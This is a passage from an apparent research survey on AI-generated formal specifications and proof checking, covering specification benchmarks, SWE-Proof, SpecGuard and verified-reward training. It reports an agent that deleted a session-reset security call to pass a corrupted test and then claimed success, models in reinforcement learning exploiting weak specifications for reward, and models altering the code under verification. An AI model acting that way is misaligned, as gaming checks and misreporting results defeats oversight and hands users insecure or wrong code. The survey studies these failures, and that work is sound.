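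Spec-Harness's scores are approximate. The tool uses five test inputs per method and changes each output in up to five ways. Two doctoral students rated 100 verified specifications without seeing the scores, and the tool's overall verdict matched theirs on 67. Most of the disagreements came from preconditions that reject valid inputs, which the overall verdict does not count directly. On the 55 specifications for which FormalBench's formula gave a score, that score followed the students' ratings of completeness more closely than Spec-Harness's score did. However, only 27% of the mutants that FormalBench's formula counted as caught had failed because of the postcondition. The others had timed out or failed to verify for another reason.

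### Fifteen thousand verified specifications

For the main experiment, Misu and colleagues ran six language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and CodeLlama-34B. They used eleven prompt setups from three published systems (SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench). The test data were two sets of Java methods, SpecGenBench with 120 methods and another set, also called FormalBench, with 662. They also ran Houdini and Daikon, two older tools that don't use a language model. The models saw the code with its class and method names removed, so the task was to describe an existing program rather than formalise a request.

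Together the systems produced 14,936 outputs that OpenJML verified. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were just the original method, unchanged. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, usually the body of the method, so OpenJML had verified a different program. OpenJML verified 255 outputs from one combination of model and prompt, covering 38.5% of the larger set, but none of them contained any specification.

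Misu and colleagues then counted a specification as adequate if its postcondition accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications met both thresholds.

| Tool and benchmark | Tasks verified | Tasks with an adequate specification |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini, SpecGenBench | 94% | 2% |
| Houdini, FormalBench | 67% | 0% |
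| SpecGen at its best, SpecGenBench | 68% | 44% |
| SpecGen at its best, FormalBench | 37% | 11% |

Houdini ranks first by verification rate and close to last by adequacy because of how it builds specifications. It fills templates with a method's variables to produce many candidate clauses, then removes each one that the verifier refutes. The verifier assumes preconditions and never refutes them, so Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, so the proofs did not apply to any valid run of the program.

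Daikon, which infers rules from recorded runs, fails differently. For the absolute value function, it typically produced a rule that if the input is one of three recorded values, the result is one of three recorded outputs. This rule is true of the program but leaves nearly all of its behaviour unspecified.

The 35.6% probably understates what newer models can do, since several of the six models were old by the time of the study. A second experiment tested three coding agents. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, which Misu and colleagues built, used gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent could call the verifier, and in one condition it could also see its Spec-Harness scores. The final scoring used tests that no agent had seen.

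| Agent and benchmark (120 tasks each) | Adequate, without → with scores | Verified, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench sample | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| Codex, FormalBench sample | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench sample | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

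The scores helped every agent on both sets, but the gain was statistically significant only for Codex and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. Each agent ran once per task, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. By contrast, an optimiser that searched for better prompts using only the verifier's messages improved a weak prompt but never beat the best handwritten one. Such messages help to get a specification accepted, but they give no incentive to make it more complete.

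The fall in verification rates is a small example of the trade-off between scope coverage and behaviour coverage. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and the agents had only ten tool calls per task. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the adequacy target but did not verify. Some of these might have verified with more tool calls. The feedback also relied on a trusted implementation to supply the right outputs, and someone commissioning new software doesn't have one.

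### Starting from a request in words

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents translate ordinary language into specifications. The agents had to turn each of 581 problem statements from Codeforces, a programming contest site, into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust.

Contest sites have good examples of wrong behaviour. On Codeforces, a participant can "hack" someone else's solution by submitting an input designed to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, a good precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid and the solution answers wrongly, a good postcondition should reject that answer. On average, each problem had 158 cases that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject. Verus could not always decide a case by proof, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles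 specifications into ordinary Rust code, and ran that code on the case.

An agent had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and saw only three sample cases, all of them examples of correct behaviour. A specification had to pass every test to count.

| Model | Passes every test | Passes the tests of right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
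| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The bottom three models often wrote specifications that did not compile, so their scores partly reflect how well they could write Verus code. Nearly a fifth of all the specifications GPT-5.3-Codex wrote accepted everything they should but also accepted something they should have rejected.

One problem asks for the numbers from l to r to be split into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so for the numbers 3 to 6 it accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6. Another problem asks for four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. The model wrote a function to compare two rectangles by this ratio but never used it, so its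 postcondition accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a ratio of about 17.1, when the sticks also allowed a square, with a ratio of 16.

GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote incomplete preconditions. A third problem gives n rectangles, guarantees that n − 1 of them share a point, and asks for a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. Both models checked the coordinates but left out the guarantee. Without it, the required point may not exist, so no one could prove that a correct program meets the specification.

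Agarwal and colleagues asked whether the models had misunderstood the problems. They looked at 187 problems that had exactly one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python, so it evidently understood most of them well enough to program them. The comparison slightly favors programs, because a program only has to produce right answers, while a specification also has to reject wrong ones.

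The problems that GPT-5.3-Codex passed also varied from run to run. It passed 56% to 58% in each of three runs, but only 35% of the problems in all three runs and 76% in at least one. Several attempts would therefore help a user who could tell which one was right.

### Asking a model, or several

One way to choose among attempts is to have a language model judge them. GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed.

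Another way is to take a vote, which fails when the errors are correlated. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, five were right, but eight shared the mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so a vote picks a wrong specification.

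Dai and colleagues' remedy is to build two small formal languages for each task. Both can express the right specification, but a formula in one cannot be translated into the other just by renaming its parts. The model writes the specification in each language, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. They tested this with Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Among accepted specifications that allowed all the right outputs, those from the new method rejected 96.2% of buggy programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative. A task gets no specification if its two versions are never proved equivalent.

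Agents can still agree on a specification that is too weak. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) therefore uses mutation as a check in addition to comparing specifications across agents.

### A specification that admits no input

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what different scores can miss. They wrote several specifications for one requirement: given any integer x, return an integer y greater than x. Their tests used the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with x + 1 and x + 2 as correct outputs and x and x − 1 as incorrect ones.

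| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| none | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| none | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| false | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The specification in the last row gets full marks on its postcondition, but its precondition admits no input, so every program meets it, including one that always returns 0. A benchmark that scores only postconditions, and tests them separately from the precondition as Nair and colleagues did here, would rate it perfect. Its completeness under Spec-Harness would be zero, because a wrong output counts as rejected only if the precondition admits the input.

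Nair and colleagues wrote these specifications themselves and did not measure how often models make the mistake. Houdini, an automatic tool, made it in most of its output. Language models also write preconditions that exclude valid inputs, as with changeCase, but none of these studies shows them excluding every input nearly as often as Houdini did.

The larger part of the study is less informative about models. Nair and colleagues collected 350 Lean tasks from two benchmarks, VERINA (189) and CLEVER (161), and ran four systems on them, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. On the VERINA tasks, between 85% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that passed Lean's type checker. Only VERINA had behaviour tests. Of the 756 attempts on its tasks, 185 passed these tests, 469 failed and 102 had no result. The researchers report that 357 of the 469 failures came from errors in the evaluation software and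 that they could not confirm a real fault in the specification for the other 112, so the figures give no usable success rate.

One of their examples is a faulty reference specification, which the benchmark treats as the right answer. CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base a and height h has a misplaced bracket, so it constrains the result only when a is 0. With a = 2 and h = 3, it would accept an area of 999. The model's specification required ah/2, which is 3. Scoring the model by agreement with the reference would mark its better specification wrong.

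Low scores can also come from the difficulty of proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval tasks in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A language model then had to prove that each specification accepted the right outputs. Specifications by the best writer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the tasks. The best prover could prove the same for only 30% of specifications written by human experts, so the 28% mostly reflects how hard the proofs were rather than how good the specifications were.

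### From short functions to systems

Success rates in these experiments range from close to zero to nearly 80%, but they can't be compared because the tasks, languages, budgets and pass marks differ. The studies agree more closely on the kind of failure, which is a specification too loose to reject wrong outputs. In Spec-Harness, 18.9% of verified specifications accepted every right output they were tested on but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. Hacks revealed the same fault in Verus specifications. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which, of GPT-5's Python contracts that raised no false alarms, only 39.5% rejected every mutant. A postcondition that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it lets a wrong program pass with a valid proof, as happened when researchers disabled IronFleet's check for repeated requests.

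All the tasks were small. Misu and colleagues left out methods that return nothing, and their scores don't cover what a method must leave unchanged or which errors it may raise. Agarwal and colleagues excluded decimal numbers and used problems that fit in one file. Contest problems also state their input ranges and output rules explicitly, which few requests for real software do, but they are harder than everyday code in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90% of the problems in the easiest group and 50% of those in the hardest.

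If a model got each function's specification right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all the specifications in a 20-function module right about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). Real systems would probably do better, because their functions call each other, and a caller's failed proof can expose an error in a specification. If a postcondition is too loose, the proof of a caller that relies on it fails, as with Dafny and the absolute value of 3. If a precondition is too strict, the proof fails wherever a caller passes an excluded input. But the top-level specification, which the user relies on, has no callers whose proofs could expose its errors.

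## Experiments: proof checkers in place of tests

A proof checker can replace a benchmark's tests only if every task has a top-level specification. Researchers have produced such specifications for hundreds of real software issues and used them to judge an AI agent's work. Others train models by rewarding them for writing verified programs, and mathematicians use Lean to check proofs that AI systems find.

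*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches formal specifications to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench checked by human reviewers. Each task contains an issue reported in a Python project, the code before the fix, the developers' fix (the reference patch) and a set of tests. The agent sees the issue and the code, writes a patch, and normally passes if its patch passes the hidden tests.

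### A histogram with its top cut off

One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library. When a user drew a histogram in outline, the vertical axis did not stretch to fit the whole plot, because the library computed the plot's bounds from a simplified list of its corner points. The pipeline that Ma and colleagues built, BenchProofer, turned this issue into a formal task in four steps:

1. An AI agent read the issue, the code, the reference patch and the tests, and wrote a specification. It requires a function to return a box that contains every point in a list and touches at least one point on each of its four sides, or no box if the list is empty.
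2. The corrected function calls another one, sampledVertices, which the fix doesn't change. Verifying that function and everything it calls would take too long, so the agent wrote an axiom instead: with simplification switched off, sampledVertices returns all the points in their original order.
3. The agent rewrote the fix in Lean as a loop that widens the box point by point, and used the axiom to prove that this reference implementation meets the specification.
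4. It also rewrote the faulty code, which had to fail against the same specification.

For the points (0, 0), (1, 8) and (2, 3), the specification permits only the box that runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and 0 to 8 vertically. A box of height 5 would leave out (1, 8), and one of height 20 would have no point on its top edge. The specification is strong, but it covers only one function. It does not require the histogram's axis, which the user complained about, to use the box. Whether the axis does so depends on the rest of Matplotlib, which only the tests exercise.

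A task entered the benchmark after passing a series of checks, and any failure sent it back for revision. Some checks were mechanical. The reference implementation had to verify, the faulty version had to fail verification, and the verifier had to reject at least 80% of the small mutations of the reference. The proof could not use shortcuts such as Lean's "sorry", which accepts a statement without proof. The reference patch had to pass the original tests.

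In the adversarial gates, language models look for counterexamples, and a program checks what they find. The models run the real library functions on inputs that might violate an axiom. They write incorrect programs that might pass verification and correct programs that might fail it. They also trace the reference implementation and the Python patch step by step, looking for a difference. A separate gate runs both on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Lean code can't run as Python, so for Lean tasks this gate uses an agent's Python translation, which Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in the guarantee.

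They built every task in three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python with contracts; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. As a control, they also wrote each specification in structured English, which no verifier can check.

### What Claude Opus 4.8 did with them

The table gives the share of the 500 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 passed under each condition. For structured English, an audit by language models replaces the proof.

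| What the agent has | What it must pass | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue only | Tests | 85.0% | same run | same run | same run |
| The issue only | Tests and audit | 58.2% | same run | same run | same run |
| A verifier; writes its own specification | Tests | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| A verifier; writes its own specification | Tests and proof (or audit) | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 57.2% |
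| The names of the functions and files to change | Tests | 88.2% | same run | same run | same run |
| A correct specification | Tests | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| A correct specification | Tests and proof (or audit) | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 80.0% |

In the audit, a language model looks for a test that the agent's patch fails and the reference patch passes. Without a specification, 425 patches passed the hidden tests, and the audit overturned 134 of them, or about 31.5%, leaving 291. Ma and colleagues write that it overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is 134 as a share of all 500 tasks. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether this run took place, since one appendix describes it as not yet carried out and another lists it as complete. A similar audit in the same appendix overturned 122 of 421 passing patches, or 29.0%, so the disputed run isn't the only evidence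 for an effect of this size.

A correct specification raised the pass rate on the tests from 85% to about 95%. Part of that gain comes from the specification revealing which functions need changing. An agent that received only these locations had a pass rate of 88.2% in the main table, but between 91.4% and 93.0% in four repeated runs with Nagini. The specification itself adds 6.9 points on average according to the main table, and about 4 according to the repeated runs. The repeated runs show no gain beyond the locations for fixes that touch more than one file.

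Agents that had to prove their work against a supplied specification did not weaken the specification to make the proof easier. At most 15 of the 7,079 supplied clauses were missing in any run.

Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. Their evidence is that requiring a proof lowers scores by an average of 0.9 points for agents with a formal specification, while the audit lowers them by 17.8 for agents with the English version. But the two groups faced different checks. The formal proof is about an implementation in the verifier's language, and a panel of language models then judges whether the agent's Python patch does the same thing. The panel accepted more than 99% of the patches it judged. Nobody ran the audit's counterexample search on the formal group's patches, so some of them might also have failed it. Running the same audit on both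 groups would settle this. On the hidden tests, the only check both groups shared, agents with English specifications did slightly better than those with formal ones.

### When the agent writes the specification

An agent that writes its own specification and proves that its code meets it passes the tests about as often as one that does neither. Averaged over the three verifiers, the proof requirement lowers the pass rate by only 0.1 points, while the audit of patches from the unaided agent lowers it by 26.8. A valid proof is therefore little evidence that code is correct when the same agent wrote both the code and the specification.

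To examine the specifications directly, Ma and colleagues asked the agent for a specification and an implementation that verifies against it, but no patch. In each of four runs with Nagini, 499 or 500 of the 500 implementations verified. Three language-model auditors then judged each specification on five properties, using the verifier and the real library code to test their objections. Across the three verifiers, 56% of the specifications passed.

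| Property | What it requires | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound axioms | Assumptions about unchanged code are true | 1.9% |
| Admissible | The precondition admits every input the correct code handles | 3.1% |
| Sound | Correct code can verify | 13.1% |
| Complete | Faulty code cannot verify | 3.9% |
| Faithful | The specification covers all the behaviour the issue requires | 42.5% |

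Here the agent left some functions out, but it mostly wrote tight enough specifications for the ones it included. In short programming exercises, the usual fault is instead a postcondition too loose to reject wrong outputs. Deciding what to specify is a separate task in a large code base, and a verifier does not warn about functions the specification omits.

Success also varied between attempts at the same task. Over four runs with Nagini, the agent wrote an acceptable specification every time for 118 tasks, never for 139, and only in some runs for the other 243.

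Bad specifications tend to accompany bad patches. When Ma and colleagues audited the specifications that agents had written alongside their patches, 92.3% failed the audit where the patch had failed its tests, compared with 50.5% where the patch had passed. The auditors saw neither the patches nor the test results. This correlation doesn't show that bad specifications cause bad patches, because a hard issue can cause both. About half the successful patches came with a faulty specification, so the agent didn't need a good one to succeed. In about three quarters of the Nagini runs, the agent started editing the repository before any version of its formal work passed verification, so the proof often came too late to guide the first attempt at a fix.

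### Larger changes

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose Python tasks come from three other projects. Its reference patches change about ten times as many lines on average as those in SWE-bench Verified, although its issue descriptions are about as long. All three verifiers failed on 22 of the 266 tasks because the old and new code computed the same values, so no precondition or postcondition could distinguish them. In 16 of these tasks, developers had moved or renamed code. For example, one patch renamed six commands in a web browser, and the hidden tests checked for the new names. Two tasks changed how other code must call a function, two changed internal data structures, and two changed side effects such as how a process handles its input.

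The other results come from the 242 tasks that BenchProofer could formalise in every language.

| What the agent has | Passes tests | Also survives audit |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 61.2% | 17.4% |
| The locations to change | 61.2% | not run |
| A correct formal specification | 55.8–59.9% | not run |
| A correct English specification | 73.1% | 31.4% |

The formal specification did not help on these tasks and may have hurt slightly, while the English one raised the pass rate by about 12 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that the formal version draws the agent's attention to a small part of the change. An average patch modifies or adds nine functions, but the formal specification usually describes only one or two. The English documents cover more. In one of the earlier tasks, for example, the English version also required that a fix send no extra query to the database, which none of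 the formal versions did. For large changes, a fuller description seems to help an agent more than a precise description of part of the job, even if nothing can check the fuller one.

The audit rejected almost three quarters of the patches that had passed the tests. Larger patches give an auditor more places to find a difference from the reference, so patch size may partly explain the figure.

### Whose intent the specification records

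The agents that built SWE-Proof took the intent behind each task from the issue, the reference patch and the tests. A specification therefore counts as correct in these results if it agrees with the benchmark's own answers, which are sometimes wrong or arbitrary. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

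The gates in BenchProofer would not catch such a test. They require the reference patch to pass the test, which it does, and the specification to agree with both. In one scikit-learn task, a function returns a list of thresholds, and the issue proposes limiting them to at most 1. The developers instead made the first threshold infinite, and the hidden test requires exactly that. Nobody could work this out from the issue, so a specification must either give the agent the answer by mentioning infinity or be unfaithful to the test.

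Ma and colleagues found this conflict in 17 of the 500 tasks under Nagini, 37 under Velvet and 11 under Lean, and they let the specifications for those tasks reveal more than the issue does. The unaided agent failed 75 tasks, so conflicts like these could account for a noticeable part, though probably not all, of the ten points that a supplied specification adds. Comparing the problems OpenAI flagged with the rest would give a better estimate.

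Flawed reference answers also affect the audit. If an issue leaves some behaviour open, two patches can differ and both be right. The audit discards a difference when a language model judges that the task doesn't require the behaviour, but the model bases that judgment on the same incomplete issue. Some of the 134 overturned patches may therefore be acceptable to the person who reported the problem. An auditor can also miss a real fault.

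The auditors do agree with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for complete agreement, was 0.76 for the overall verdict on the specifications and 0.87 when a stronger model repeated a similar audit. High agreement makes the figures repeatable but not necessarily correct, since models that share a misunderstanding will also agree. Ma and colleagues inspected some tasks by hand and found them correct, but they don't say how many. They fairly describe the auditors' verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

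### Tests that contradict the request

If a test contradicts the issue, no patch can satisfy both, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a task that required a security fix to reset a user's session identifier, but the test had been deliberately corrupted. The agent deleted the call that resets the identifier and reported that all tests passed.

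SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before any agent starts work. One language model reads the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. A second translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two, so that each test supplies its input to the specification. Lean then tries to prove

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no program f can meet both the specification and the tests. The proof is a calculation. If the specification gives 5 for some input and the test demands 6, every program must violate one of them. Lean guarantees that the two formal versions conflict. Whether the issue and the original tests conflict depends on the translations.

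Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and compared SpecGuard with a simpler method that takes a majority vote of five judgments by a language model. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | SpecGuard | Five-vote judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the conflict | 57.0% (51.1% with a Lean proof) | 60.2% |
| Reports no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Gives no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
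| Reports a conflict in the original, uncorrupted task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

Biyani and Dvijotham stress that SpecGuard misses conflicts about a fifth as often as the judge. But with this model it also reports slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, because it gives no verdict in a third of cases. If a user also held back the tasks without a verdict, this would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones. With another model, Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard reported 72.8% of the conflicts. Some of the false alarms could be real conflicts if the original tests have flaws like those OpenAI found.

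Lean proofs have the advantage that a reviewer can check what they rest on. A manual audit of 60 certified cases found 52 specifications faithful, two weak and six spurious. Of the 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham traced, 69% came from the step that connects specification and tests, and none came from Lean's proof checking. On another benchmark, which has short, self-contained problems, 180 of 187 generated specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones. For SpecGuard, as for SWE-Proof, fitting a specification to a large code base is harder than writing one for a small function.

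The method also needs the issue to determine the behavior that the test checks, and in 51 of the 349 tasks the issue doesn't. SpecGuard should return "no verdict" in these cases, but it certified a conflict in 32% of runs on such tests. The verdict was correct because the tests were corrupt, but the issue alone could not have justified it.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public Python projects in 2026. SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with a proof, and missed one. It gave no verdict on the other twelve.

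### Rewards for verified programs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier scores answers automatically and rejects any program not proven to meet its specification, which makes it seem an ideal scorer. But the model learns to satisfy whatever specification the training task contains.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, describes training open-source models to write Dafny programs this way. The training tasks were derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and came with formal specifications. During the first run, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of this gain came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. A new run excluded underspecified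 tasks and let models revise their programs in response to the verifier's messages. It raised the pass rate on the refined benchmark from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploitation.

The training method explains why a few weak specifications can do so much harm. It is called group relative policy optimisation, and it scores each answer against others to the same prompt. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

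(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a task asks for the absolute value, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. Three of four answers are real attempts that fail to verify, so each gets a reward of 0. The fourth always returns 0, so it verifies and gets a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25, which puts the useless program 0.75 above the mean and each real attempt 0.25 below it. Training then makes the useless program more likely and the real attempts less likely. Weak tests have the same effect, but a developer may trust a reward more when it comes from a proof.

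*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse task, in which the model writes a specification for a finished Dafny program. A verifier alone gives almost no guidance here, because it also accepts vacuous postconditions. If every answer in a group verifies, all get the same reward and every advantage is zero, so training does not favor exact specifications over vacuous ones.

SpecRL adds a second score based on output mutation. A language model chooses wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept, and a specification that verifies earns more reward the more of them it rejects. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. The weak specification below covers only non-empty lists and requires the output to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one also requires the output to be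 in the list unless the list is empty.

| Input | Wrong result | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3,1,4,1,5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |

Both specifications verify, but the second now scores higher. Adding a rule that the result for an empty list must be −1 would bring the score to 1. The first three rows also show why the Matplotlib specification needs its clause about touching a point. Without it, any sufficiently large box would satisfy the specification.

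On a benchmark unlike its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SpecRL produced output that passed verification 50% more often than output from a model trained on example specifications. Its completeness score was 26% higher. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. Huang and colleagues measure completeness with the same kind of test they use as a reward, so the 26% figure may somewhat overstate the improvement.

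Like program mutation, SpecRL treats the program as correct, which makes sense for documenting trusted code. The models in the thesis have the opposite problem of writing a program for a given specification. SpecRL's wrong results could still help filter out training tasks whose specifications accept too much, but only for tasks that have a trusted solution to run.

### Powers of 3, 4 and 7

Mathematicians have successfully used formal proof checkers on AI-written proofs, but they face the same difficulty in making formal statements match the intended problems. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, a Lean version of problem 124 from the list of Paul Erdős's questions. Aristotle found a proof, and Lean accepted it. This version of the problem soon turned out to be much easier than the one specialists had worked on.

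The problem starts with different whole numbers d<sub>1</sub>, …, d<sub>r</sub>, each at least 3, for which

1/(d<sub>1</sub> − 1) + … + 1/(d<sub>r</sub> − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

The Lean version allowed the exponent 0, so each base also supplies a 1, which makes a short proof possible. The proof adds the powers of all the bases in increasing order. Let a be the next power to add, and for each base d, let d<sup>e</sup> be the smallest power of d not yet added. The powers of d already added total (d<sup>e</sup> − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1) because a is the smallest power remaining. By the condition above, these totals add up to at least a − 1 over all the bases. Each new power is therefore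 at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so it never leaves a gap, and every positive whole number can be reached.

Aristotle's proof did not settle a harder question that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed in 1996, in which the exponents start at 1 or higher and the bases have no common factor. Without the three 1s, the total for 3, 4 and 7 is smaller by 3, and the argument fails.

The Lean statement has some basis in Erdős's own wording, because he didn't mention common factors when he returned to the problem in 1997. If the exponents start at 1, that version is false, because the even numbers from 4 to 16 meet the condition but can only produce even sums. Allowing the exponent 0 makes his wording true, so that is a reasonable reading. Lean could confirm that the proof was correct, but someone had to read the old papers to find out which problem the proof solved.

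*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* lists problem 728 among the open Erdős problems that Aristotle has proved. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, while a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. If a and b only have to be at least some fixed fraction of n, a = n is a trivial answer, because both expressions become n!b!. Contributors to the website that collects these problems ruled this out by also requiring a and b to be well below n, and the proof from January 2026 is of that version.

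Formal statements are now reviewed largely in public. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, where contributors check each other's statements and correct them when a suspiciously easy proof turns up. Software can compare a proved theorem with the agreed statement and list the axioms behind it, as with the false proof of Fermat's theorem. It can't check whether the agreed statement expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask. Even experts can take a long time to get a statement right. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent result by Peter Scholze, a team of mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

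## Surveys and user studies: how people write and check specifications

Only the owner of a payroll system or a warehouse robot can confirm that its specification matches what they intended, but owners usually aren't trained to read formal specifications, unlike the mathematicians who review Lean statements in public. A few research groups have tested how well people read and write formal specifications. Others have asked verification engineers how they check theirs, or have built tools for users who can't read a formula.

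### Red until Blue

Linear temporal logic has only a few operators, including G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand it. The idea came from a talk on robot planning, where the speaker made a mistake explaining the logic and nobody objected, although some of the audience knew it.

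The participants were 158 students, from three successive years of a logic course at one US university, and 29 researchers who had encountered the logic before. The first round, with 90 of the students, was for collecting good questions. In the later rounds, participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, mostly about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

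| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

One formula that readers often got wrong was

Red U Blue.

The formula Red U Blue ("Red until Blue") requires Blue to come on at some point and Red to be on in every state before that. If Red stays on forever and Blue never comes on, the formula is false. Many readers thought it was true, probably because "until" in everyday English doesn't imply that the awaited event will happen. A guard can obey the order "keep the door locked until the engineer arrives" even if the engineer never comes. Greenman and colleagues found that half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 and two of the researchers misread U in this way. They missed the liveness requirement, that Blue must eventually come on, so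 the formula was stricter than they believed.

Another common mistake is more dangerous because it makes a specification weaker than its owner believes. The formula Red → X X X Red concerns only the start of a run. If Red is on in the first state, it must be on again three states later. Several people, including researchers, read it as a rule about every moment, which would need a G in front. Without the G, any system that starts with Red off meets the formula, whatever it does afterwards. Leaving out a G was also the most common mistake in writing formulas, and it appeared in at least one answer to every writing question in every round.

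Experience reduced the errors but did not remove them. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", one researcher wrote F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which requires Red to be on in some state and off in every later one, but also allows it to be on in any number of earlier states. Fifteen students made the same error. Greenman and colleagues call the formula G(Red) U ¬Red unsatisfiable, which seems to be a mistake of their own. Under the usual definition of U, the formula is true whenever Red is off at the start, because there is no earlier state in which G(Red) has to hold.

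Some of the trouble came from notation. The course's modelling language, which was based on Alloy, used "after" for X, and students used the word to join two events, as in English. The tool accepted these formulas because it treated a space between two terms as "and". Alloy's maintainers agreed to stop giving spaces that meaning, so such formulas now produce an error.

The participants worked without a solver, and all the students had the same teacher. A tool that displays example runs would probably have exposed some of the mistakes. It would not help someone who built the same misunderstanding into both the system and the formula, because the two would match.

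### Capture the flag

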